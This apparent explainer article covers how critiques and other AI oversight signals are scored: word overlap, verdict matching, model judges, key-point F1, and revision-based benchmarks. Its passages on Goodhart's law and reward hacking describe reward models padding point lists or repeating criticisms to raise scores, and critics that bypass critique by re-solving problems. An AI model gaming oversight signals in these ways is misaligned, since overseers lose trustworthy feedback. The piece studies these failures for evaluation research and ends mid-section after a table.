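# Judging feedback by its effects: how critiques and other oversight signals are evaluated

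## What feedback is for and two ways to score it

A critique is a written account of what is wrong with a piece of work, often with advice on how to fix it. Teachers critique essays, programmers critique each other's code, and language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now critique both. A critique of an AI system's work is an oversight signal, which is any output that people or programs use to check or correct an AI system. Numerical scores and simple preferences for one answer over another are also oversight signals.

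Anyone who builds or relies on a system that writes critiques needs a way to tell which critiques are better. One way is to compare a critique with something already trusted, such as an expert's critique of the same work, which gives a reference-based score. Another is to let somebody use the critique and see what changes, which gives an outcome score. The two scores can disagree, and an arithmetic problem about shopping shows why.

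### A wrong answer and two critiques

Notebooks cost $4 each, and a shop takes 25% off any order of ten or more. Mira buys twelve and pays with a $50 note. How much change does she get? A language model answers in four steps:

1. 12 × 4 = 48.
2. 25% of 48 is 12.
3. 48 − 12 = 38.
4. 50 − 38 = 12, so she gets $12.

Step 3 is wrong. The notebooks cost $36 after the discount, so Mira should get $14. An expert writes, "The method is right, but the arithmetic in step 3 is wrong: 48 minus 12 is 36, not 38."

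Suppose two critics (the models or people that write critiques) look at the same solution. Critique A reads: "The method is right, but the arithmetic in step 2 is wrong: 25% of 48 is 14, not 12." Critique B reads: "Add the discount back on. 38 and 12 make 50, yet the full price was 48." Critique A matches the expert's wording almost exactly, but it is false because 25% of 48 is 12. Critique B doesn't mention step 3, but following its suggestion leads straight to that step.

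A crude reference-based score counts the words a critique shares with the expert's. To get an outcome score, we give each critique to a reviser, the model or person that changes the work after reading the critique (often called the "actor" or "refiner" in research papers). Suppose the reviser follows the advice and does nothing else. With critique A, it changes the discount to 14, gets a price of 34 and arrives at $16 in change, which is also wrong. With critique B, it finds the subtraction error and arrives at the correct change, $14.

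| | Critique A | Critique B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on the solution | wrong | wrong |
| Words in common with the expert's critique | 15 of 19 | 5 of 16 |
| Answer after revision | $16 (wrong) | $14 (right) |

The reference-based score ranks critique A first, and the outcome score ranks critique B first. The top row of the table gives the verdict, which is the critic's judgement that the answer is right or wrong. Both critiques give the correct verdict, so a test that looked only at verdicts would give both full marks. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) object to verdict-based tests because a model can correctly call a solution wrong without offering any usable analysis.

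*CriticGEC* (2026) describes a program for correcting Chinese grammar that collects several critiques of the same sentence and looks for the advice most of them share. Comparing the critiques as text is unreliable because two of them may give the same advice in different words, so the program has a reviser apply each critique and then compares the resulting edits character by character.

The notebook example is contrived. A reference-based score that checked whether the critique had found the faulty subtraction would also rank B first. And a reviser that redid every line would reach $14 with either critique, or with none, so we could learn nothing about the critic from its success. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite case, in which the feedback is sound but the reviser is too weak to carry it out.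 The paper treats usefulness as depending on both the critique and the reviser, so the same critique can be useful to one reviser and useless to another.

### Three uses, three outcomes

People use feedback to revise a piece of work, to decide whether to accept it, and to train a model. The table above measures only the first use, and the ranking of the two critiques depends on which use is measured.

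A tutor deciding whether to accept the notebook solution needs a reliable way to make that decision, but doesn't need a corrected version. If the tutor trusts the critic, critique A works as well as critique B, since both lead the tutor to reject a solution that deserves rejection. But if the tutor checks critique A first, the tutor finds that 25% of 48 is 12, concludes that the critic is wrong, and may well pass a wrong solution. Feedback for this purpose should therefore be scored by how often the tutor decides correctly, including on solutions that were right from the start, where a confident critique of a non-existent error can get correct work rejected.

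The policy is the model being trained, and a reward model is a second model that scores or ranks the policy's answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method in which the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. On the notebook problem, the policy might write eight solutions, and the reward model should give the highest scores to those that end in $14.

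Many reward models return only a number, but others write out their reasons first. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) define a generative reward model as one that writes a critique comparing the candidate answers and then names the one it prefers. Such a model is a critic whose output goes to a training algorithm. With only two candidates to choose from, it can easily reach the right verdict for a bad reason, and a developer who rewards it for right verdicts alone will reinforce the bad reason too. A reward model that reasoned like critique A would still mark the notebook solution down, but it might not mark down the solutions that deserve it across thousands of other problems. The quality of the trained policy is evidence of whether it does.

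Researchers have treated these abilities as separate for some time. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models on several related tasks. These include giving a yes-or-no verdict on whether an answer contains flaws, naming a flaw, rewriting the answer in light of a critique, and judging whether a given critique is valid and helpful. A model that is good at one of these tasks may not be good at the others.

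### Intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation

People who built translation and search programs were arguing about this long before chatbots. In *Evaluating Natural Language Processing Systems* (1996), Sparck Jones and Galliers distinguished intrinsic criteria, which relate to a system's own objective, from extrinsic criteria, which relate to its function, meaning the part it plays in its users' larger purpose. Intrinsic evaluation assesses the output itself, and extrinsic evaluation assesses the task that the output serves.

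Their example, which the workshop report *Coherent Approaches to Evaluation* reproduces, is a translation program. The quality of its translations is intrinsic, while how easily human editors can tidy them up is extrinsic. If the program and its editors count as a single set-up, how quickly they produce finished translations becomes intrinsic, and the extrinsic question is whether those translations are useful for, say, scanning the literature of a field.

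We can widen the system boundary for critiques in the same way. For the critic alone, the corrected answer is an extrinsic result. If we treat the critic and reviser as one system, the corrected answer is that system's output, and we can still ask whether Mira got the right change. Every outcome score measures effects only up to some boundary, which somebody has to choose. Sparck Jones, in *Towards Better NLP System Evaluation* (1994), thought there was no single correct way to evaluate a language system. She concluded from the study of search engines that processing is only as good as the use people make of it.

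Resnik and Lin (2010), in *Evaluation of NLP Systems*, describe the standard extrinsic procedure. The evaluator runs the whole application with the component, runs it again without that component or with a rival in its place, and compares the results. For a critic, the evaluator compares the reviser's output with and without the critique.

The definitions Belz gives in *That's Nice . . . What Can You Do With It?* (2009) apply to critiques almost unchanged. Reference-based scores, which compare outputs with reference outputs, are intrinsic. Outcome scores are extrinsic because they measure the effect on something outside the system, such as how well people perform a task. Tang and colleagues make a similar distinction using terms from control engineering. Open-loop evaluation judges a critique in isolation, while closed-loop evaluation applies the critique to the work and judges the correction.

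Belz complained that language technology had all but abandoned extrinsic tests. Researchers checked their automatic measures against human ratings of quality, but nobody checked the ratings, and they treated any disagreement as the measure's error. The same problem can arise when researchers score critiques against an expert's reference critique. If the expert overlooked an error, a critic that finds it loses marks for departing from the reference.

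The usual excuse for avoiding extrinsic tests was the cost of running a new experiment for every new system. Belz proposed that researchers check a cheaper measure against an extrinsic result once, while developing the measure, and then use it on its own.

### Validity

Belz's proposal is a check on validity, the degree to which a score measures what its users take it to measure. The idea comes from educational and psychological testing. *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* quotes Kelley's 1927 formulation, "whether a test really measures what it purports to measure". Researchers developed formal methods for answering that question when testing for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies these methods to tests of language models, which often try to measure something equally abstract, such as "reasoning".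 The usefulness of a critique can't be observed directly either.

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of evidence for validity. Content validity is the extent to which a test covers the whole quality being measured, rather than just the part that is easy to measure. Scoring a critique by its verdict has poor content validity because it ignores everything else the critic wrote. Criterion validity is how well a score agrees with an external standard, and its predictive form is how well the score predicts performance in real use. To find the criterion validity of a reference-based score, a researcher would collect many critiques, score each against its reference, give them all to revisers or decision-makers, and see whether the critiques with higher scores helped more.

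A measure is valid only for a particular purpose. Word overlap with an expert's critique may be a good measure of whether a trainee has picked up the house style but a bad measure of whether the trainee finds errors. Outcome scores need the same scrutiny, because the accuracy of a revised answer is direct evidence only about that answer, and using it to judge the critic requires a further argument.

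### Oversight, and scores that become targets

Critiques matter to AI oversight because some work, unlike the calculation of Mira's change, is too long or too difficult for a person to check unaided. Saunders and colleagues, then at OpenAI, started from the fact that training on human feedback depends on people's ability to judge what a model produces. If people judge carelessly, or cannot judge, the model may learn to give answers that look good but are flawed in ways that exploit the evaluator's biases. Scalable oversight is the problem of giving useful feedback on tasks that are hard for people to judge. An AI critic might help by pointing out the flaws.

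The plan depends on critiques being easier to check than the work itself. This is plausible for many errors. For example, confirming a bug in a program usually takes less effort than finding it. In one of Saunders and colleagues' artificial tasks, a model adds two six-digit numbers and the critique names one wrong digit and gives its correct value, so the reader only has to check that digit.

A reference-based score requires a trustworthy reference, and an outcome score requires some way to recognise a better outcome. Both are easy to find for school arithmetic but scarce for work that experts struggle to check, where the scores would be most useful for oversight.

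Both kinds of score are already used to train models as well as to measure feedback. Li and colleagues describe an earlier method that trains a reward model by rewarding it for writing critiques similar to human ones. Kim and colleagues reward a critic with a score that depends partly on how the revision turns out.

The economist Charles Goodhart described the danger in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, reprinted as Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*. He observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. Similarly, a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target. The familiar wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", is too absolute. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern used that wording in *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities.

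*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) restates the law for AI training. Developers want to maximise true quality, but they can only maximise a proxy built from human annotations, AI labels or automatic checks. The proxy is misspecified whenever it ranks outputs differently from true quality. Word overlap is misspecified in the notebook example because it ranks A above B. The mistake is small when comparing two critiques, but it grows in training, which reinforces whatever scores well. Early on, high proxy scores go with real quality. Under heavier optimisation, the policy drifts towards outputs unlike those in the evaluator's training data, and superficial features come to dominate the score. A critic trained on word overlap could score very well by mastering the phrase "the method is right, but the arithmetic in step" without ever learning to subtract. A score based on the revised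 answer has a different flaw, since it would give full marks to a critique that reads "the answer is $14" and criticises nothing.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how a score's decay under training depends on its errors. In this model, the score is true merit plus error, and training selects ever higher scores. If extreme merit is more common than extreme error, the top-scoring outputs are still good, and optimisation remains useful. As extreme errors become relatively more common, the top scores come mostly from error. Further selection then achieves nothing, and in the worst case it lowers true quality. A score that is right about most ordinary critiques can still fail this way if its rare mistakes are large and training runs long enough to reach them.

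## Scoring feedback against reference text, labels and key points

Word overlap is the crudest reference-based score, and it ranked the two notebook critiques in the wrong order. Other methods compare the critic's verdict with a known label, have a second model grade the critique against a human one, or count how many of an expert's points the critique makes. These methods allow for differences in wording, but most of them rely on another language model's judgement, which can also be wrong.

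### Word overlap

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU in 2002 to evaluate machine translation. It takes two inputs, the text under test and a reference text, and compares their n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. When researchers apply it to critiques, the work under review plays no part in the calculation. *CodeFuse-CR-Bench* (2025), a test for programs that review code, gives the formula:

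BLEU = BP × exp(w₁ log p₁ + w₂ log p₂ + w₃ log p₃ + w₄ log p₄)

Here pₙ is the share of the critique's n-grams that also appear in the reference. With equal weights, the exponential is the fourth root of p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄. The brevity penalty, BP, stops a critic from scoring well with only a few words that are likely to match. It is 1 unless the critique is shorter than the reference, in which case it is exp(1 − r/c), where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the critique.

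ROUGE is a family of similar scores for summaries. One version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps, and compares its length with the lengths of the two texts.

Suppose a loop in a program skips the last entry of a list, and a human reviewer writes, "This loop stops one item before the end." One model comments, "This loop stops one item after the end." Another comments, "The last entry never gets processed."

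| | "…one item after the end" | "The last entry never gets processed" |
|---|---|---|
| Is it true? | no | yes |
| Single words matched | 7 of 8 | 1 of 6 |
| Pairs matched | 5 of 7 | 0 of 5 |
| Runs of three matched | 3 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| Runs of four matched | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.59 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.88 | 0.14 |

For the false comment, 7/8 × 5/7 × 3/6 × 2/5 is 1/8, and the fourth root of 1/8 is 0.59. A programmer who believed that comment would shorten the loop, and the program would skip two entries. BERTScore, a later measure, is meant to compare meanings instead of exact words. *CRScore* (2024) cites evidence that BERTScore can also fail when a text with errors resembles the reference in wording and style.

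In code review, where programmers comment on each other's proposed changes, overlap scores agree only weakly with people's judgements. *Deep Assessment of Code Review Generation Approaches* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.22 between BLEU, an overlap score, and human scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that both ranked the comments in the same order, and 0 that the two rankings were unrelated. The median BLEU score did rise with the human score, so an average over thousands of comments may carry some information. But the ranges of BLEU scores overlapped too much to infer the human score of a single comment.

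*From Static to Dynamic* (2026) ran a narrower test, measuring how well each automatic score agreed with people's judgments of whether each comment in a sample had found a known defect. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, BLEU-4 reached 0.27 and ROUGE-L 0.21.

BLEU is no better as an absolute measure of quality. In the studies surveyed by *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (2025), models' top-ranked comments scored between 1% and 12% on BLEU-4. Google's guidance for translation calls anything below 10% "almost useless". Yet in the surveyed studies where people inspected generated comments, they judged between 48% and 56% of them valid.

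Researchers have known about the problem for years but still report the score, usually alongside another measure. *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training* (2022) reported BLEU-4 but also had people rate comments from 1 to 5 for information and relevance, because review comments are "diverse and non-unique". *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026) still measures BLEU against the human comment. Its program writes a list of comments for each change, and the evaluation scores only the one closest to the human reviewer's, so the result is an upper bound on the score of the comments a user would see. The paper also checks what code change each comment leads to.

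### Matching the verdict

Two test sets, both called CriticBench (Luo et al., 2023; Lin et al., 2024), score critiques against labels instead of reference text. The critic receives a problem and a proposed solution, analyses the solution and ends with a verdict of "correct" or "wrong". The solution's label depends on whether its final answer matches the true one. A critique passes if its verdict agrees with the label, whatever the analysis contains.

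The method takes little effort and avoids disputes about wording. It typically errs by passing critiques that have the right verdict but a false analysis, like critique A in the notebook problem. If half the solutions are wrong, a critic that guesses at random will pass about half the time.

Tang and colleagues measured how often this happens. They took 100 problems from the mathematics part of Lin's CriticBench, had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write the critiques, and asked graduate students in science and engineering to judge them.

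| | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good critique | 55.3% | 14.6% | 69.9% |
| Poor critique | 26.0% | 4.1% | 30.1% |
| Total | 81.3% | 18.7% | 100% |

Verdict matching passed 81.3% of the critiques, and nearly a third of those were poor. It passed 86% of all the poor critiques (26.0 out of 30.1 percentage points), so it hardly filtered out bad analysis.

The 14.6% in the top row appears to show the opposite mistake, good critiques that failed because of their verdicts, but it is much weaker evidence because it measures consistency more than quality. The students answered one yes-or-no question about each critique, and the question depended on the verdict. If the verdict was right, they checked whether the critic had missed the real error in a wrong solution or invented an error in a correct one. If the verdict was wrong, they checked only whether the analysis contradicted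 it. A critique that approved every step of a faulty solution and then called the solution correct therefore counted as good.

The 26.0% figure doesn't have this flaw, although it comes from one critic on one kind of problem. Tang and colleagues used it as part of their argument for scoring the corrected solution instead.

### A judge with a reference critique

A language model can mark the whole critique, including the analysis that verdict matching ignores. *CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4 the critique under test and a reference critique of the same answer. GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning, then gave a mark from 1 to 10. The researchers fixed the reference's mark at 8, which gave the judge a point of comparison and let a better critique score higher than the reference. The references covered nine kinds of task, including translation, summarising, mathematics and programming.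 GPT-4-turbo drafted the references, and human experts reviewed and corrected them.

The reference made a large difference to the judge. Lan and colleagues had three experts rate a set of critiques and measured how closely each model's ratings followed theirs, on a scale where 100 means the same ranking. GPT-4-turbo scored 66.18 with the reference and 47.26 without it, while people averaged 79.03. These models are old now, but the size of the gap is still informative. GPT-3.5-turbo, a weaker judge, gained less than one point from the reference. A model has to understand a reference critique to use it. Model judges usually favour long texts, but the researchers found no sign of this bias when GPT-4 had a concise reference.

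Another possible bias, that the judge favoured its own model family's style, is harder to rule out. Among the critics in the paper's main results, GPT-4-turbo had the highest average mark for feedback, 7.84, and the next best got 6.03. But GPT-4-turbo had also drafted the references, and GPT-4 gave the marks. GPT-4-turbo may well have been the best critic of its day, but such a bias would have produced the same ranking.

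Lan and colleagues also tested whether better-rated feedback led to better corrections. Two revisers used critiques from three sources to revise mathematics and programming answers, and the researchers checked the revised answers against known solutions and test cases.

| Source of the critiques | Rating | Correct after revision by InternLM2-20B | Correct after revision by Llama2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
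| Llama2-70B | 2.24 | 7.15% | 5.33% |
| InternLM2-20B | 7.53 | 10.33% | 12.47% |
| Human-corrected references | 8.00 | 50.50% | 42.34% |

The order is the same in every column, which supports the ratings, but the gaps between ratings don't match the gaps in results. For the InternLM2 reviser, moving from the worst-rated source to the middle one added about three percentage points, and moving from there to the references added forty, although those two ratings differ by less than half a point. The middle source's 7.53 may be a misprint, since the same critic's averages elsewhere in the paper imply about 5.0 if all nine tasks count equally. The researchers set the references' 8.00 in advance rather than measuring it.

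The human-corrected critiques may have done so well because they revealed the correct answers to the reviser. GPT-4-turbo had those answers when it drafted the mathematics and programming critiques, because the researchers had found those tasks too hard to critique otherwise, and the answers could easily have carried over into the finished critiques. The critiques may instead have located the errors well, which is easier for a critic that has the answer. The pass rates fit both explanations. Counting the critiques that contain the final answer, or repeating the experiment with those answers removed, would distinguish between the explanations.

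### Counting key points

*The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced MetaCritique, which splits each critique into the smallest statements that make sense on their own and checks them separately. Unlike a single mark from 1 to 10, this shows which parts of a critique affected its score. GPT-4 writes a reference answer and a reference critique, splits the critiques, and checks the statements. Precision is the share of the critique's statements that are true. Recall is the share of the reference critique's statements that the critique contains or implies. The final score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low whenever either is low.

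Critique A of the notebook problem, which scored best on word overlap, scores badly on this test. It makes three statements: the method is right, the arithmetic in step 2 is wrong, and 25% of 48 is 14. Only the statement about the method is true, so precision is 1/3. That statement is also the only one of the expert's three points that critique A makes, so recall is 1/3.

Li and colleagues use a simpler version with a single list of key points. A checking model labels each point as matched (the critique makes it correctly), missing, or misstated. If m points are matched, u missing and e misstated, precision is m/(m + e) and recall is m/(m + u + e). Both fractions have m on top, so their harmonic mean is 2m divided by the sum of the two denominators:

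F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Suppose the list for a business plan has five points. A critic makes three correctly, leaves one out, and calls the sales forecast too low when it is too high. Then m = 3, u = 1 and e = 1, and the score is 6/9, or 0.67. If the critic had not mentioned the forecast, u would be 2 and e would be 0, and the score would rise to 6/8, or 0.75. A misstated point lowers the score more than a missing one because it reduces both precision and recall.

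The simpler formula counts only points on the list, so the critic could add ten invented faults about other parts of the business plan and still score 0.67. MetaCritique would catch them because its precision check covers everything in the critique.

MetaCritique's main evidence is that its scores correlate with human scores at between 0.84 and 0.90, compared with between 0.38 and 0.51 when GPT-4 simply rated each critique from 1 to 7. The human scores came from people labeling individual statements rather than rating whole critiques. GPT-4 had extracted those statements, and people checked them against answers and critiques that GPT-4 had also written. The researchers then put the human labels through the same F1 formula. The correlation therefore tests whether GPT-4 labels statements as people do, not whether the statements covered the right points or whether F1 is a good way to combine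 the labels.

In a separate experiment that tested usefulness more directly, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4 revise each answer twice, once with each of two critiques. Both human and GPT-4 judges tended to prefer the revision based on the higher-scoring critique.

The method's typical error is to deduct marks for every lesser point in the reference that a critique omits, even when the critique names the one fault that matters. In the method's own results, critiques written by people had the highest precision of any source, 83.19%, but their overall score of 64.02 put them fourth out of five, behind GPT-3.5 and two small open models. The human critiques had about three statements each, while GPT-4's references had seven.

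Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, tried to fix this by comparing only core points, not quibbles. They labelled 49 critiques by hand as sound or unsound and tested which automatic method best reproduced the labels. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, F1 on the core points of a human critique matched 45 of the labels, and F1 on all points matched 42. The same model matched 36 when it judged without a human critique. With the cheaper GPT-5 mini, the human critique raised the total from 24, about what guessing would give, to 42. The sample is tiny, but unlike Sun and colleagues' human scores, these labels don't depend on the formula under test.

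Wang and colleagues also used such scores to train reward models, and two of the scores failed. When they rewarded recall, the model learned to list many points to raise its chance of matching the human reviewer's, and its results on other tests got worse. Rewarding F1 worked for longer, but late in training the model began to repeat the same criticism, so the researchers had to instruct the comparing model to check for repetition first.

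### When several critiques are good

The main objection to methods that use a reference critique is that one piece of work can deserve many different critiques. One reader of an essay may attack its evidence and another its structure, and both may be right. *On Assessing the Relevance of Code Reviews Authored by Generative Models* (2025) adds that human review comments are often ambiguous and sometimes mistaken, so it is hard to defend any one as the only correct response. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) rejects BLEU and ROUGE partly because one piece of code can need several comments and one comment can apply to several pieces of code.

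Collecting more references solves only part of this problem. BLEU can use several references and give credit for an n-gram that appears in any of them. If a second reviewer in the loop example had written, "The last entry never gets read," the true comment about the last entry would score 0.76 instead of 0, which is higher than the false comment's score. But the false comment would still score 0.59, since extra references can raise a good critique's score without lowering a bad one's. The true comment's higher score also depends on the second reviewer choosing nearly the same words.

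*On Assessing the Relevance* instead has four people rank a ChatGPT comment alongside the three best human comments on the same code. None is presented as the right answer, so the model's comment can rank first. This deals with the objection fairly well, but people must rank every new comment.

Scoring against key points doesn't depend on wording. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* counts how many key bugs the comments include and how many false alarms they raise, and *From Static to Dynamic* describes a judge that checks whether a comment has found a specific known defect. In principle, both methods work well for bugs, because a bug exists whether or not a reviewer mentions it. The approach is less convincing for advice. Sun and colleagues concede that recall doesn't suit creative tasks, where suggestions vary too much for anyone to collect all the good ones. If a critic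 makes a true and important point that the reference lacks, MetaCritique counts it towards precision but not recall, and Li and colleagues' formula gives it no credit.

CRScore proposes checking a review comment against claims about the code and signs of poor design in it, rather than against a reference critique. This removes the bias towards one reviewer's choice of points, but a person or program still has to produce the claims.

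The best argument for reference-based scores is that they can be used where nobody can check an outcome, as with a revised summary, which has no equivalent of a program's tests. Lan and colleagues had no pass rate to report for five of their nine tasks, including translation and summarising, and relied on GPT-4's marks for the revisions too.

Model judges also did worst on those tasks. Across all the models that Lan and colleagues tried as judges, agreement with the experts averaged 23.06 for mathematics and programming and 3.12 for the other five tasks, even though the judges had reference critiques for both. Most of those models were weak, and GPT-4-turbo did far better overall. Wang and colleagues' critiques came from a general collection that includes ordinary chat as well as science and programming, so their result suggests that newer judges do much better when they have a person's core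 points. But 49 critiques are too few to show whether this holds for any one kind of task.

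## Scoring a critique by the revision it produces

Closed-loop evaluation, as Tang and colleagues call it, needs no reference critique, only a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. It has four steps:

1. The evaluator fixes a question and a first answer, so that every critic works on the same material.
2. The critic reads both and writes a critique.
3. The reviser reads the critique and either changes the answer or leaves it alone.
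4. A checker, such as an answer key, marks the revised answer right or wrong.

After repeating this for many questions, the evaluator calculates the expected accuracy after correction:

score = E[c(y′)]

Here y′ is the revised answer, c(y′) is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and E is the average over the questions and any randomness in the models' outputs.

### Fixes and breaks

Revision can repair wrong answers, but it can also spoil right ones. The fix rate, f, is the share of wrong answers that revision makes right, and the break rate, b, is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. If p is the share of first answers that were right, then:

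accuracy after revision = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)f

The first term counts the right answers that stay right after revision, and the second counts the wrong answers that revision corrects. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) gives this formula for models that revise their own answers. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, applies it to any step that changes an answer. The formula only counts answers and assumes nothing about how models behave, so it holds exactly as long as the evaluator marks the same items by the same rule before and after revision.

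Suppose two critics review the same 100 answers, half of them right. The bold critic's advice fixes 20 answers and breaks 8. The cautious critic's advice fixes 12 and breaks none.

| | Bold critic | Cautious critic |
|---|---|---|
| Fix rate | 20 of 50 (40%) | 12 of 50 (24%) |
| Break rate | 8 of 50 (16%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
| Right after revision | 62 | 62 |
| Right after a second round | 67 | 71 |
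| Right after one round, if 20 were right at first | 49 | 39 |
| Right after one round, if 90 were right at first | 80 | 92 |

The critics tie at 62, but the bold critic is better when most first answers are wrong and does considerable harm when most are right. Revision helps only if the fix rate f is greater than b × p/(1 − p), where b is the break rate and p is the share of first answers that are right. The multiplier p/(1 − p) is 3 when 75% of first answers are right and 19 when 95% are. At 95%, a critic with a break rate above 1/19, or about 5%, lowers accuracy even if it fixes every wrong answer. The break rate therefore matters more when a stronger model writes the first answers.

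The last three rows of the table depend on the rates staying the same, which an evaluator has to test. Reitich found that rates measured on one mix of easy and hard arithmetic problems could mispredict the result on another mix. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) reports nearly constant rates over repeated rounds for one small model, Llama3-8B-Instruct.

Accuracy before and after revision isn't enough to work out how often a model fixes wrong answers and how often it breaks right ones. Reitich cites a published result in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 school mathematics problems and went from 191 right to 183. GPT-4 must have changed at least 8 right answers to wrong ones, but it could have changed as many as 17 and fixed all 9 of the wrong ones, so its fix rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

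Counting fixed and broken answers separately also shows harm that a large net gain can hide. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 open-weight models reconsider their own answers without any outside critique. On one set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B improved by 25.5 points, fixing 381 answers and breaking 44, or 19.1% of those it had originally got right. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, lost only 1.1 points on a set of yes-or-no questions, even though it fixed 122 answers and broke 159. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task.

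### One model as critic and reviser

In January 2025, Tang and colleagues released RealCritic, a benchmark built around the closed-loop score. It has 2,093 items from eight datasets, five of mathematics problems and three of multiple-choice questions, mostly on science. Six open models wrote the first answers, about half of which are right. To make the set hard, the researchers dropped questions that every model answered correctly, took wrong answers from the stronger models, whose mistakes come with detailed working, and took right answers from the weaker ones, whose working is often vague or faulty.

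Each critic was tested in two ways. In self-critique, a model answers a question, then critiques and corrects its own answer. In cross-critique, it critiques and corrects answers supplied with the test. The scores below are percentages averaged over the eight datasets.

| Model | Answering directly | After self-critique | After cross-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 56.0 | 51.7 | 55.8 |
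| Mistral Large | 58.9 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6 | 62.5 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0 | 61.0 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 54.1 | 55.1 |
| o1-mini | 59.3 | 62.6 | 65.6 |

Self-critique changed average accuracy by between −5.1 and +3.3 points, and only o1-mini, an early reasoning model, gained. Cross-critique raised accuracy by 5.1 to 15.6 points from a starting point of about 50%, but it also turned many right answers wrong. On the two datasets where this happened most, both made up of science questions, typically 15% to 30% of all items went from right to wrong. Since only half the items were right to begin with, this amounted to 30% to 60% of the right answers.

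RealCritic's main weakness is that the same model writes the critique and the correction in a single output. A model that is good at mathematics can write a useless critique, solve the problem from scratch and get full marks.

Tang and colleagues tried to prevent this. They instructed the model to check the solution step by step, stop at the first error, and keep every earlier step in its correction. They also had a second model check for two kinds of cheating: solving the problem before critiquing the answer, and pointing out an error but then working around it with an unrelated solution. When experts reviewed 100 outputs by hand, 98% followed the rules, so the researchers left the second model's check out of the final procedure. The review shows that models followed the format, but it can't show that the correction depended on the critique, because a model can write an orderly critique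 and still find the answer by solving the problem again.

A better test is to compare the first and last columns of the table, which is fair only if both cover the same questions. In all eight datasets, multiplying the direct scores by the number of cross-critique items gives whole numbers of right answers, so the two sets are the same size and very probably contain the same questions. Four of the six models scored lower after cross-critique than when they answered directly. Those four would have done better to ignore the answer they were given and solve the problem themselves, so their gains over 50% are poor evidence of skill at critique.

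On the olympiad problems, LLaMA-3.1-70B scored 31.1% when answering directly and 40.8% after cross-critique. This gain doesn't show that the critiques helped, because half the supplied answers were right and the model would have scored about 50% by approving all of them.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) gives more direct evidence that models solve problems again. In a test it describes, an older Claude model was shown 148 of its own wrong answers. When asked whether each was correct, it identified only 15 as wrong, but when asked to correct them without any hint, it got 43 right. At least 28 of those 43 were answers it had failed to identify as wrong, so it can't have been relying on a diagnosis alone.

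Even o1-mini's gain is open to doubt, because some of its direct scores are strangely low. It got 20.1% on a set of college mathematics problems where the other five models scored between 40.1% and 46.2%. After self-critique it reached 44.1%, and judging by the published percentages, it fixed 68 answers and broke one. The checker may have been unable to parse many of its first answers, a problem that the stricter format of the critique then solved. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) documents this effect in other models. The large model Hy3 gained 27.5 points from revision on one set of multiple-choice questions, but none of its answers changed on the roughly half of the questions where the checker could parse both answers.

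RealCritic's scores are out of date, since far stronger models have replaced all six that it tested. The doubts about its method still apply to any test in which the same model writes both the critique and the revision.

### A separate reviser

If another model makes the revision, the critic can't make up for a weak critique by correcting the answer itself. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced a test of this kind, JETTS, in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*. Their critics were judge models, which developers train to evaluate other models' answers, and they used the six that could write critiques. The model that wrote the first answer revised it for up to nine rounds, and the judge then picked the best version. The tasks were mathematics, programming and following instructions.

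The researchers compared revision with two simpler methods: keeping the first answer, and having the same judge choose among ten independent answers. They divided accuracy after revision by accuracy under each alternative and kept the lower ratio, so a score above 1 means revision beat both. Every judge's average score was below 1, ranging from 0.941 to 0.996.

This standard is demanding, so a score below 1 doesn't mean that the critiques made answers worse. It also penalises judges that are good at choosing among answers, because their choices set a higher baseline for their own critiques. The three judges that chose best had the three lowest scores, and Themis, which chose worst, had the highest. The scores are therefore a good guide to whether critique and revision were worth the computing time, but a poor way to rank the judges as critics.

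Zhou and colleagues read over 100 of the revisions and found a more direct reason for the poor results. Some critiques praised wrong answers for being easy to follow, so the reviser left the errors alone. Others objected to minor points of style in right answers, and the pointless revisions sometimes made those answers wrong. These judges date from 2024, so the scores are also out of date.

A separate reviser may ignore good advice. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Precise but Uncoupled*, compared two ways of organising copies of gpt-oss-120b to solve 4,181 competition mathematics problems. In one, a reviewer sent advice to a solver. In the other, three equal partners discussed a shared answer and all had to approve it before it was submitted.

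| | Reviewer and solver | Three partners |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful critiques after which the answer changed | 33.6% | 93.5% |
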